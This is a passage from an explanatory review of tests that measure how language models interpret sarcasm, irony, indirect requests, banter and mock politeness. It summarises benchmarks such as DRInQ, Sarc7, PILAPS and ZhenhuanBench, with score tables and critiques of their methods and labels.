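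An agent can also fail to consider the right reading. In both *Conversational Implicatures* and RSA, the listener can weigh only the alternatives that someone has supplied. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, had language models propose the alternatives, which they did well. The models were worse at evaluating them, and their intuitive judgements were better than their judgements on the formal measures the theory requires. If an agent considers only "joke" and "suicide threat" for Peter's message, it will miss the possibility that he is joking and also close to exhaustion.

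Finally, RSA assumes that speakers want to be understood. A person who writes "I'm fine" to hide distress does not, and Pinker's driver wants only some listeners to understand him. Estimates that assume a cooperative speaker will be systematically wrong about such people, who include some of the people an agent most needs to understand when it suspects something is wrong.

How much these errors matter depends on where the thresholds lie. With Peter's losses, an agent that puts the probability at 50% when it is really 10% loses nothing, because it would ask in either case. Near the lower threshold, mistakes are common but do little harm, since ignoring a message with a 2% chance of being sincere raises the average loss by only 0.8 compared with asking about it. At the upper threshold, the agent's stated confidence determines whether the police go to someone's home, so its designers need to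 check that confidence against real outcomes before they let the agent make that decision.

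## Tests of sarcasm, irony and indirect requests

Designers deciding how far to trust an agent's readings can start with tests of how often models correctly interpret sarcasm, irony and indirect requests. Researchers usually compare the models with people, assuming that people are good at this. People do well enough in conversation but much worse with written messages, which are what most agents read.

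### How well people do

*Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), a set of five psychology experiments, found that people overestimate how well they convey emotion and tone by email. The last two experiments traced this to egocentrism, the difficulty of setting aside one's own view of a message when judging how someone else will see it. For example, a woman who emails a colleague "Can't wait for Monday" hears her own weary tone as she types, but the colleague sees only the words, which could also be sincere.

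A writer who thinks her joke is obvious sees no need to add a smiley or an explanation. This is a problem for models like RSA, in which speakers choose their words by predicting how a listener will interpret them. An agent might wrongly conclude that she is serious, reasoning that she would have made a joke clearer.

People make both of the mistakes that an agent can make, reading too much into a message and taking it too literally. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* describes three studies by Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger, who measured how accurately people judged the tone of emails from friends and from strangers. People judged it poorly, often taking a friendly joke as hostile or missing the sarcasm in a cutting remark and taking it as praise.

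How accurately people seem to recognise sarcasm also depends on who decides the right answer. Researchers can ask the writer whether a message was sarcastic, or they can ask several readers and take the majority view. Most readers will usually agree with the majority because they make it up, but all of them can be wrong about what the writer meant. In 2022 tests on English and Arabic messages labelled by their writers, individual readers did about as well as the best trained detectors or slightly worse, although a majority vote among readers improved accuracy. A model that scores 60% against writers' answers may therefore be doing as well as a person, while the same score against readers' answers would be poor.

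Whether the writer's intent or the reader's interpretation matters depends on the agent's job. An agent deciding whether to carry out an instruction has to identify what the writer meant, even if other people would read it differently, while one that checks its user's emails before they are sent has to predict how the recipient will interpret them.

### The first tests of language models

In 2022, Ruis and colleagues tested models on indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. In one item, Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies "I have to work", which means no. The model passes if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes". A scheduling agent faces the same problem whenever someone answers an invitation indirectly.

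Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, tested a wider range of pragmatic skills, with seven tasks of 20 to 40 items each. They compared the models with 374 people who had answered nearly identical questions. Most items consist of a short story and a question about what one of the characters meant. In an item on indirect requests, a woman sees her husband Nate getting ready to leave, gestures towards the overflowing rubbish and says, "Are you going out?" In an item on irony, two children are fighting in the back of a car, and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The other tasks cover white lies, metaphors, jokes, breaches of Grice's maxims, and whether two sentences form a coherent story.

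The models ranged from GPT-2 to text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. The best two, text-davinci-002 and Google's Flan-T5 XL, were accurate overall, but models did poorly on jokes, irony and conversational maxims. Like people, the best models usually chose the literal answer when they were wrong.

One weakness of the irony task is that some of its wrong answers are easy to reject. The options for the father's remark include that the air conditioning is keeping the family cool and that he has remembered his wife's birthday, so a model only has to decide whether he is fed up with the fighting or enjoying it. A more serious weakness is that every remark in the task is ironic. A model that treated all remarks as ironic could get a perfect score, even though it would misread a father who sincerely said the drive was pleasant.

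### The same questions in 2026

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, put most of these questions to eight newer models, in English and in a version adapted for Mandarin speakers. They added 718 yes-or-no items like those Ruis and colleagues used, plus 60 items in each language from television comedies (*The Big Bang Theory* for English). The table gives the percentage of correct answers in English for five of the models.

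| Model and year | Irony, short stories | Indirect requests, short stories | Irony, television | Indirect yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 50.7 | 88.3 | 35.0 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 65.3 | 95.0 | 48.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3 32B (2025) | 77.3 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) | 80.0 | 93.3 | 85.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 97.3 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 85.8 |

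Guessing would score about 25% on the short stories and 50% on the yes-or-no answers. Even the smallest Llama model interpreted most of the indirect requests correctly, but the newer models did clearly better than the older ones on irony. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered nearly all of these irony items correctly, and it did almost as well in Mandarin, with 96% on the stories and 95% on television dialogue. Both 2026 models are "Flash" versions, which their makers offer as faster and cheaper models. Cao and colleagues also switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning so that it wouldn't interfere with their comparison of prompts. The scores may therefore understate what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

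They may also overstate how well a model would do on new material. Hu and colleagues' paper links to its questions online, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training. Cao and colleagues guarded against this in the television items by condensing the scenes and changing the characters' names. Gemini 3.5 Flash's high score on those items is reassuring, but there are only 60 of them for three tasks, so one or two difficult jokes can move a score by several points.

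The indirect answers look like the weakest area, since Gemini 3.5 Flash got one in seven wrong. But Cao and colleagues collected human answers only for the television items, so it is hard to tell whether the model misread the indirect answers or whether people would disagree about them too. DeepSeek V4 Flash's 65.8% accuracy is more worrying, because a scheduling agent that misread a third of indirect answers would repeatedly add people to parties they had declined.

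In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 openly available models on 16 sets of pragmatic questions and 22 sets about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. Larger models did better than smaller ones, and fine-tuned models did better than those without this further training. Scores on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.68, and theory-of-mind scores predicted pragmatic scores better than two tests of general language ability did. This fits Grice's view that hearers reason about what a speaker is thinking, though a more general ability could be improving both scores.

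The remaining errors still tend to be literal readings. Cao and colleagues found that models chose literal readings of conversation more readily than people did. Asking a model to think about the speaker's beliefs and intentions reduced the share of its errors that were literal readings, while asking it to reason step by step slightly increased that share. *VakyArth* (2026), a test in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, likewise found that when five models failed, they chose literal readings rather than guessing at random.

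### One question in different situations

Arai and Ren's DRInQ is harder, partly because none of its wrong answers are silly. It keeps a question's wording fixed and changes the situation. In one item, a timid house guest asks "Don't you feel cold?" of a host who is sitting beside an open, drafty window. The model has to choose between five meanings:

- Please close the window.
- You should put on a jacket.
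- I'm offering to turn on the heater.
- That was a cruel thing to do.
- I would like to know whether you feel cold.

Each wrong answer is something the question could mean in another situation. For example, the last would be right if a nurse were asking a patient. A model can't find the answer from the question alone, so it has to use the guest's shyness and the open window.

Arai and Ren picked 30 everyday questions and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, expand them to 300. GPT-4o then invented situations in which a speaker would use each question to scold, offer, apologise and so on, and wrote what the speaker would be implying. The researchers showed these items to 62 people and kept the 819 on which at least four out of five agreed about the meaning. They used that consensus as the right answer, even where GPT-4o had intended something else.

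They chose 400 hard items from these, on which people had tended to disagree with models or with the meaning GPT-4o had intended. The table shows the share each model got right when it only answered and when it also had to explain its choice. All 12 models came out in 2024 or 2025.

| | Answer only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
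| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| People | 0.88 | |

With 400 items, a score of about 0.65 has a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points either way, so the order of the top few models means little. The comparison with people matters more, but here the paper contradicts itself. The introduction reports that GPT-4o was the best model, with 76% on the hard items. The table lists GPT-4o at 62%, behind o3 and both Claude models, and the accompanying text reports that most models scored around 60%. The 76% doesn't match GPT-4o's score on all 819 items either, which was 82%. It may be left over from an earlier version of the test, and the table is more reliable.

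The gap between o3's 67% and people's 88% comes partly from how Arai and Ren built the test. They kept only items on which at least four in five annotators agreed. If the human score comes from those same annotators, it could hardly have been below 80%. They also chose the hard items partly because models had disagreed with people on them, which lowers the models' scores. The hard set helps show how models go wrong, but it doesn't show how often they would in ordinary conversation.

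Llama 3.3 70B got 95% of the indirect requests right in *PILAPS* and 58% of the hard items in DRInQ. The same model can look excellent or mediocre depending on which wrong answers it has to reject, so customers learn very little from a company's single advertised score for "understanding indirect language".

Arai and Ren describe two common errors. One is assuming bad intent, as when a model interpreted an older sibling's offer to carry the shopping as a sneer. The model seems to have treated the sibling's confident manner as condescension, while people gave the speaker the benefit of the doubt. The other is reading too much into a detail. In one example, a parent who earlier ignored a child's request for louder music asks, with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this to mean "Please lower the volume," but a model chose "I apologize for not considering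 your love for music." The sheepish look was a real clue, but people thought it showed only that the parent was embarrassed to be asking again.

In both cases the human answer was the plainer one, and the model read too much into the words. The other tests found overly literal errors, but a test can reveal only the errors that its answers allow. Hu and colleagues' irony items offer a tempting literal answer and few tempting over-readings, while DRInQ offers several meanings that go beyond the words. There is evidence of both faults, and a designer who had seen only tests like Hu and colleagues' might make an agent less literal and cause it to over-read more.

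Extra instructions helped small models but did little to stop larger ones from over-reading. Arai and Ren tried telling the models to be charitable, to ignore details that had no clear bearing on the question, or to consider the question on its own before bringing in the context. The last worked best. With such instructions, GPT-5 nano rose from 41% to 73% on the full set and GPT-5 mini from 71% to 81%, while larger models' scores hardly changed.

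When GPT-4o wrote a question as an insult or a rhetorical remark, people agreed with the intended meaning nearly 90% of the time. They agreed less often when it wrote a request or an offer, which are the messages an agent is most likely to act on.

### Types of sarcasm

In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify the type of sarcasm, if any, in 690 lines of dialogue from an existing sarcasm collection that draws on television. Four people sorted the lines into seven types of sarcasm or "not sarcasm". Brooding sarcasm, for instance, hides resentment behind politeness ("Sure, I'd love to stay late again"), while deadpan sarcasm is flat and unemotional.

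Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had the best accuracy, 57.1%, when it reasoned step by step. That is about six percentage points better than always answering "not sarcasm", which would have scored about 51% because about half the lines were not sarcastic. Gao and colleagues also report macro-F1, which scores each type separately, penalising both missed cases and wrong guesses, and then averages the scores. Gemini 2.5 had the best macro-F1, 0.37. A fifth person who labelled the same lines scored 0.67 against the original four people's labels, so people also find the types hard to tell apart.

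Gao and colleagues also tried prompting the model to identify the emotion of the situation, then the emotion of the remark, and to look for a mismatch. The table shows Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy with each method, alongside the figures for human agreement.

| Type | Step by step | Emotion prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | 6% | 9% | 39% |
| Deadpan | 33% | 50% | 55% |
| Polite | 10% | 33% | 57% |
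| Manic | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Obnoxious | 25% | 39% | 67% |
| Raging | 25% | 42% | 71% |
| Self-deprecating | 26% | 35% | 87% |
| Not sarcasm | 91% | 66% | 95% |

The emotion prompt helped with six of the seven types but made the model much worse at recognising sincerity. With the prompt, the model found sarcasm in 34% of the sincere lines, up from 9%. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' method had the same side effect.

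Mistaking sincere remarks for irony would be a serious problem in ordinary conversation, where most remarks are sincere. Suppose 8% of remarks are ironic, the figure for conversation between friends, and the model catches all of them. With the emotion prompt, it would flag about 31 sincere remarks in every 100, so only about a fifth of its flags would be right. With step-by-step reasoning, it would flag about 8, and about half its flags would be right. Both shares would be lower in practice, since no model catches every ironic remark.

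When unsure, the models tended to answer "not sarcasm" or "deadpan", and they chose "deadpan" even for flat remarks that contained no sarcasm. They could also mistake friendly teasing for an attack. In one scene a character playfully tells his friend "you big liar!", and every model labelled it obnoxious sarcasm.

All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and *PILAPS* suggests that newer ones would do better. Most agents also don't need to tell brooding sarcasm from deadpan. If a customer writes "Wonderful, another delay", a support agent only needs to know that the customer is unhappy. *Sarc7* probably understates how well models would do at that simpler task.

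### Other kinds of English, and other languages

Listeners also need to know how people talk locally. Joshi (2025), in *'Are you joking, mate?'*, recalls that soon after he moved to Australia, a colleague asked him, "Hey, how are you going?" He had studied English for more than 20 years, but he replied, "I am taking a bus," because he took the greeting for a question about transport.

Joshi and his colleagues built a test called BESSTIE from Google Maps reviews and Reddit posts in Australian, Indian and British English. They gave it to nine freely available models, including Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and the much older RoBERTa and mBERT. The models detected sarcasm 62% of the time in Australian English and about 57% of the time in Indian and British English. They did better at judging whether a text was positive or negative.

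The BESSTIE figures show that these older models were poor at detecting sarcasm in all three varieties of English tested. They don't show that the problem is specific to non-American English, as Joshi's headline implies, because BESSTIE contains no American English. Joshi compares the figures with a score of 97.5% on American texts, but that score is for judging whether a text is positive or negative, a task the models also did better than sarcasm detection in BESSTIE. The models were no better at detecting sarcasm in British English than in Indian English, so the sarcasm figures don't show that models do best with native varieties either.

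*VakyArth* also tested five models in four Indian languages. Gemma 4 31B did best in them, although it is a general-purpose model that Google had not specialised for those languages. Developers therefore can't assume that a model built for a region will be the best at understanding what its speakers mean, which is a reason to test models in the language they will be used in.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell satirical sentences from factual ones in Romanian news. Satire uses irony and exaggeration to ridicule real people or events. The researchers first replaced parts of each sentence with English, German, French or Italian. On 391 sentences that people had checked, GPT-5 mini scored a macro-F1 of 69.5%. Gemma 4 31B scored 68.1%, which rose to 72.6% after training on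 similar sentences. Older open models scored between 37% and 55%, partly because the researchers counted badly formatted answers as wrong.

The task partly explains the low scores. The models saw one sentence at a time, with tags replacing the names of people, places and organisations. A reader told that a minister "heroically" opened a bus shelter might need to know which minister, or at least which newspaper reported it, to tell whether it was a joke. An agent has the same problem if it reads only one message from a long chat.

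### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests ask a model to choose from a list of possible meanings, which an agent doesn't get with a message. *VakyArth* also found that models scored differently when choosing a meaning than when judging whether a conclusion followed from what someone said. It concluded that recognising an implied meaning and reasoning about it are separate skills. Arai and Ren accept that their multiple-choice format is only a stand-in for conversation and may hide other reasonable interpretations.

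The tests also supply the context. DRInQ's items mention that a guest is timid, a student is panicked or a parent looks sheepish. Kao and Goodman found that the scene alone was nearly enough to work out the weather that people had in mind, so a test that describes the scene may already provide much of the information needed to interpret the remark. Text messages don't come with such descriptions, so in real use an agent has to find these facts itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that agents will get better at pragmatics as developers give them memory and other sources of context. That seems plausible for an agent with two years of someone's messages, but memory wouldn't help an agent reading its first email from a stranger.

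GPT-4o's scenes are also a little unusual. Arai and Ren had people write situations for some of the same questions, then asked other people to compare the two sets. These raters judged GPT-4o's situation more novel in 37% of cases and the human one more novel in 22%. Asked to turn "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" into an insult, one person wrote about a husband speaking after his wife's attempt at a nice meal had failed. GPT-4o wrote about an adult child mocking a parent's messy dining area. People were more likely to infer the intended meaning from the human-written situations. A model that does well on unusual scenes may not do equally well on ordinary ones, which have fewer clues.

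The models read only transcripts, which also leave out the tone of voice that the television audience could hear. Gao and colleagues think this is one reason the models did badly on brooding, deadpan and polite sarcasm, which depend on how someone speaks and on the relationship between the speakers. This makes the test unfair for a model that will run a voice assistant, but fair for an agent that reads email, because a person reading the same email can't hear the sender either.

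Researchers choose test items in a way that removes many of the messages that would trouble an agent most. Arai and Ren left out about 19% of the items they tested because fewer than four out of five people agreed on the meaning. That makes sense if every item needs a right answer. But when five sensible people can't agree on what someone meant, an agent ought to be unsure too, and might do best to ask. A model loses no points for always being certain if the test has no such items.

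One test, *Nek Minit* (2025), did let models answer that they needed more context. It asked them to explain the sarcasm in 150 texts from each of BESSTIE's Australian and Indian sections, and they could also answer that a text was not sarcastic. But every text was sarcastic, and the expected answer was always an explanation, so the test could not reward a model for correctly answering that it needed more context, or detect one that would call any text sarcastic.

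Finally, these tests mostly treat the model as a listener. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026) notes that earlier work has mainly asked models to classify, rate or choose between things other people have said. A model that picks "Please close the window" as the meaning of the timid guest's question has understood the guest. If the same model ran the host's house, it would still have to decide whether to shut the window itself, mention the draught to the host, or leave it to the host to respond.

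## Tests of banter and mock politeness

In the *Sarc7* test, every model misread a character's playful "you big liar!" as an attack. An agent that reads a group chat will see many such remarks and has to work out whether they are friendly. Mock politeness creates the opposite problem, because the speaker uses kind words to be unkind.

### What makes an insult friendly

Suppose someone loses an online game and gets the message "You're awful at this. Please uninstall." The message is banter if it comes from a friend who has sent it every Friday for three years, but bullying if a stranger is sending it for the fourth time that evening. The friend's message is harmless because the two know each other well and have a history of trading insults, and because the loser insults the friend back (perhaps with "Says the man who got killed by a chicken") and seems to enjoy it.

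In *No Aggression, Only Teasing*, Dynel (2008) argues that teasing between people who are close builds solidarity and contains no real aggression, however hostile it looks. She treats banter as teasing that goes back and forth over several turns, so it matters whether the target answers in kind. Her account is of limited use to an agent because, if a tease is friendly by definition, the agent must find out whether a remark is friendly before it can call it a tease.

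Michael Haugh and Derek Bousfield, who studied banter among men in Britain and Australia, put more weight on how people judge a remark. In a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *Jocular mockery (and mock impoliteness)*, they describe mock impoliteness as potentially rude behaviour that people judge not to be rude. They trace this judgement to a shared belief in "not taking yourself too seriously", and add that people in a group may judge the same remark differently. In Improbable Research's own example, someone tweeted that the British food critic Jay Rayner had a "face like monkfish genitalia", and Rayner happily reprinted the tweet in a book. An agent that hid the tweet to protect him would have kept him from seeing something he was glad to use.

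The target's reaction is useful evidence, but it can mislead. Maíz-Arévalo (2015), in *Jocular mockery in computer-mediated communication*, studied 24 Facebook exchanges in which British or Spanish users mocked a friend or themselves. She sorted the responses into three types taken from *Jocular mockery, (dis)affiliation and face* (Haugh, 2010). Targets accepted the mockery in 21 exchanges, ignored it in three and never rejected it. In one exchange, a man posted a photo of himself in a yoga pose, and a friend wrote that he wouldn't be impressed until the man levitated. The man replied "haha, very funny". But Maíz-Arévalo points out that people who reject a joke risk looking humourless, so some of those who laughed may have minded.

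Silence is even harder to interpret. A woman posted a photo of herself with her new kitten, and a friend replied with a link to a website of cats that look like Hitler. The woman never answered. Maíz-Arévalo thinks she may have taken offence, though people also ignore comments because they see them too late. Users often marked their jokes with winking faces, repeated letters or typed laughter. An agent could look for these markers, though a bully can add a winking face too.

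A remark may hurt even when its target knows it is a joke. Napoli (2024), in *You’re such an idiot, but I’m only joking*, asked British and Italian men and women to imagine nine jokes from close friends and rate how offensive each one was, from 1 to 6. In one, the respondent says "hope to see you soon" and the friend answers "Just as long as it's not too soon". In another, a friend offers to go to the ticket office because the respondent's tired face would scare the staff. Napoli told respondents that the friends never meant to offend, but how acceptable they found the jokes still depended on a combination of what the joke attacked and the respondent's gender and culture.

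An agent can correctly identify a message as banter but wrongly conclude that it did no harm. The people involved may also interpret the message differently from one another. In *Aggression in Banter*, Technau recorded banter among students and young graduates in Mainz, Germany, and concluded that differing interpretations seem to be part of banter's nature. A test that gives each insult a single correct label leaves out these differences.

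### Insults in public comments

*Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) tested three models on 5,080 comments from YouTube videos that had attracted a lot of abuse. Two people judged 1,334 of the comments harmful and 3,746 harmless. The models received each comment on its own.

| Model | Harmful comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1,122 | 143 | 89% |
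| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,167 | 354 | 77% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 961 | 83 | 92% |

Some of the false alarms were playful or exaggerated remarks. GPT-4.1 flagged "Can't sing for nothing!!!!", and Claude's false alarms often involved roasts, sarcasm or casual swearing. Gemini tended to flag expressions of concern, such as "please take care of yourself". The models also missed cruelty in mild language. GPT-4.1 did not flag "every time I see you in the hospital I smile", and Claude often overlooked comments like "Send this man back to Arkham" (the asylum in the Batman stories). In both kinds of error, the models seem to have relied too much on how harsh the words were.

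Muminovic found these patterns by reading a sample of the errors and did not count how many false alarms were jokes, so the study gives no error rate for banter. The models also made different mistakes, and there were only 12 harmless comments that all three flagged. A platform that acted only when all three agreed would therefore have raised very few false alarms, but it would have missed more abuse. All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

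A more basic limitation is that most people who comment on a popular video don't know its creator. The models had no relationship to take into account, and the two people who labelled the comments couldn't ask the creator how they felt.

### Telling a model who is speaking

Models do take relationships into account when told about them. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) kept the jokes the same but changed the speaker and listener. In one experiment, five models played the listener and wrote a reaction. GPT-4o scored how well the listener took the joke, from 1 for complete rejection to 5 for a fully positive response. The table gives the average scores when the speaker belonged to a more privileged group than the listener, such as a rich person joking with a poor one.

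| Model | Friends | Boss to subordinate | Subordinate to boss | Relationship not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

The models were most lenient about jokes between friends, although GPT-4o was just as lenient when a boss joked with a subordinate. This roughly fits the linguists' accounts. But social identity affected the score at least as much as the relationship did. Telling the models that the speaker and listener were friends raised the score by about 0.3 points on average, compared with leaving the relationship out. Swapping the friends' identities, so that the poor one told the joke to the rich one, raised it by about 0.4.

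Kim and colleagues found the same bias in a separate experiment on intentions, even with jokes that mentioned no social group. The models judged a joke malicious 46% of the time when a non-disabled person told it to a physically disabled person, and 21% of the time when the roles were reversed. They hardly ever chose "uncertain", though it was an option. The models assumed bad intent here because of who the speaker was, whereas models in DRInQ did so because of the speaker's manner. If two friends tease each other and one uses a wheelchair, an agent with this bias might read the wheelchair user's jokes as harmless fun but the other friend's as bullying.

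The jokes came from existing collections, and many disparaged a social group, so they differ from the personal insults that friends trade. The word "friends" also gives a model much less information than a shared history would. In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) looked at shared history more closely, using arguments rather than banter. They had GPT-4 write conversations between friends, relatives and partners, and gave each conversation two backstories, one that made a chosen character more sympathetic and one that made the same character look worse. For example, a mother's "You should spend more time at home with me" might express grief with one backstory and an attempt at control with the other.

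When 91 people judged 120 of these conversations, they rated the chosen character's messages as more harmful after reading the unfavourable backstory, though the effect on individual messages was small. Shen and colleagues then tested how well three models picked out the harmful messages, measured by F1 score. The unfavourable backstory raised GPT-4o's score from 43 to 46, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 45 to 37 and Llama 4's from 53 to 37. The favourable backstory raised all three scores by about two points or less. An agent with access to years of messages could therefore still draw the wrong conclusions from them.

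### Private messages and game chat

Few studies directly test banter in private chats, mainly because few people will share their messages with researchers. The closest is a study of harassment, *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025), which collected 80,053 Instagram direct messages from 26 teenagers, some of them at risk of suicide. The test used 7,525 messages that the teenagers had received, of which human labellers judged only 40 to be harassment.

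Lu and colleagues gave Llama 4 Scout each message along with the 50 before it. Early versions often mistook slang, joking or heated exchanges for harassment, so they added a second pass in which the model reviewed its own flags more cautiously. This cut the false alarms from 156 to 109. The final system caught 24 of the 40 harassing messages, and 18% of its flags were correct. A widely used toxicity detector caught 13 and raised 135 false alarms, while a set of 30 classifiers trained on public posts caught 16 and raised 82. These results probably overstate how well the Llama system works, because Lu and colleagues refined its instructions using the same messages they tested it on.

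Harassment was about 50 times rarer here than in the YouTube sample, so false alarms are a much bigger problem. With the same error rates as on YouTube, GPT-4.1 would catch about 34 of the 40 harassing messages and wrongly flag about 286 others. Only about one flag in ten would be right, compared with nearly nine in ten on YouTube.

The labels treated as correct answers are doubtful. Two labellers judged each message and agreed 97.2% of the time, but almost every message was harmless, so they would have agreed on nearly 97% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.112. When one labeller saw harassment, the other usually didn't, and a third person had to decide. None of them was the teenager who had received the message. They saw only the message and the ten before it, so they couldn't tell whether the teenager had laughed,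 hit back or gone quiet. An agent could often learn more by waiting for the next few messages.

The model also wrote replies for the teenagers to send. Three evaluators found these more helpful than the teenagers' own replies in 80 of 100 cases, though less natural. At most 41 of the cases came from messages that people had labelled as harassment. The rest came from messages the system had flagged, and most of those flags were probably false alarms, so the model may have written some of its replies to calm down friends who were only joking.

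Game chat is easier to obtain. For *CONDA* (2021), Weld, Huang and colleagues collected 45,000 messages from 1,900 matches of *Dota 2*, a team battle game, and labelled them in context. *ToxBuster* (2023) found that game chat differs enough from social media to need its own training data. "I'm coming to kill you" would be a threat elsewhere, but in a game it may just describe play. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023) reports that earlier messages and information about the speaker improved detection by 3% and 5% in two games. They made no significant difference in *Dota 2*, possibly because that dataset contained only messages visible to both teams.

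*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) uses acted conversations instead. It calls them "authentic" cyberbullying conversations to distinguish them from ones written by language models, but they came from teenagers playing assigned roles such as bully and victim. In one scenario, a shy boy invites his classmates to his ballet performance. These conversations can show what bullying looks like, but they are of little use for testing banter because the roles determine in advance who is hostile. There seems to be no comparable test for workplace messages. The closest evidence comes from the bosses and subordinates that Kim and colleagues invented.

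Moderation data can stand in for private chats only when testing whether models mistake crude or exaggerated words for abuse, which they clearly do. The labels record what outsiders found harmful, so they can't show whether a model recognises an insult that the target enjoyed. The error rates don't carry over to private chats either, because abuse is much rarer among friends. Mistakes can be serious, as police have arrested people over jokes. Before a company lets an agent block or report people over private messages, it would need to test the agent on chats from consenting users and ask the recipients how they took each remark.

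### Polite words as an attack

Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026), in *The Mask of Civility*, asked six models to classify 100 Chinese dialogues as polite, impolite or mock polite. In one dialogue, a man arrives late at a barbecue, and a friend marvels that someone so busy has honoured the restaurant with his presence. Without examples or definitions, accuracy ranged from 72% for Qwen-Max to 86% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao. Zhang and colleagues examined the errors of one model, Kimi K2, and found that it often mistook mock politeness for real politeness but was much more reliable with open rudeness.

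With only 100 items, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the ranking means little. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one item labelled mock politeness, an interviewer asks an actor whether he would play an ugly character. The actor laughs and says of course, and the interviewer says, "That's great." The exchange could easily be friendly teasing. A remark like the one at the barbecue could also be banter if the latecomer's friends always greet him that way, so an agent needs to know the relationship too.

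*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, by Kang, Gong and colleagues, describes a much larger test, ZhenhuanBench, which they released in October 2026. Its 1,592 items come from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama about rival consorts. In one scene, a consort congratulates a pregnant rival on conceiving within a few days. Everyone knows the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment hints that the child isn't his. The Empress sees the insult, but a less perceptive consort takes the remark as praise.

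Kang and colleagues took the correct answers from 47 hours of commentary by a dedicated analyst of the series, and found support in a second source for about two-thirds of the items. Two of the four tasks are multiple-choice questions about what the speaker intended and what a particular listener privately concluded. In the third, the model describes in its own words how every listener reacted, and a second model marks the answer. In the fourth, the model judges whether a remark is polite, mock polite or openly rude. The table shows percentage scores on the 791 public items.

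| Model | Overall | Speaker's intent | One listener's conclusion | All listeners' reactions | Type of politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.5 | 73.2 | 79.6 | 58.4 | 89.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 74.5 | 78.8 | 53.3 | 89.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.8 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 53.4 | 77.4 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.2 | 41.4 | 34.2 | 26.9 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 56.7 | 66.1 | 67.5 | 27.4 | 67.9 |

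The best 2026 models recognised mock politeness about nine times in ten, far more often than GPT-5 did. They were much worse at describing how everyone present would react. An agent in a group chat needs that skill, because explaining a veiled insult to someone who missed it could start a quarrel.

Kang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model. They turned the analyst's readings into 338 worked answers, each setting out the evidence, the mismatch between words and feeling, which of the listeners noticed, and what the speaker intended. Training on these, followed by a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers matching the analyst's, raised the model's multiple-choice score from 36.8% to 55.7%. Further reinforcement learning brought diminishing gains, so they began sampling 16 answers to each training question to find questions the model got wrong but could sometimes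 answer correctly. Extra practice on these raised the score to 67.0%. The model's score for describing listeners' reactions barely changed, so it had become much better at picking the right reading from a list but little better at producing one.

It is unclear how much this training would help with ordinary messages. The training and test scenes come from different episodes but have the same characters. When Kang and colleagues changed the characters' names, the trained model's score held steady, but the score of Qwen3.8-Max, a much larger model without this training, fell from 68% to 58%, probably because it had been relying on prior knowledge of the drama. On outside tests of sarcasm, the trained model improved by only a few points. A model trained on scenes of palace rivalry might also be too quick to read sincere compliments at work as insincere.

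Giving a model a definition of mock politeness doesn't reliably help. Zhang and colleagues reported that definitions generally improved accuracy, but their figures show gains for only three of the six models. Kang and colleagues tried adding a textbook definition for three models on ZhenhuanBench, and all three scored 5 to 16 points lower.

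## Tests of hedges and tentative messages

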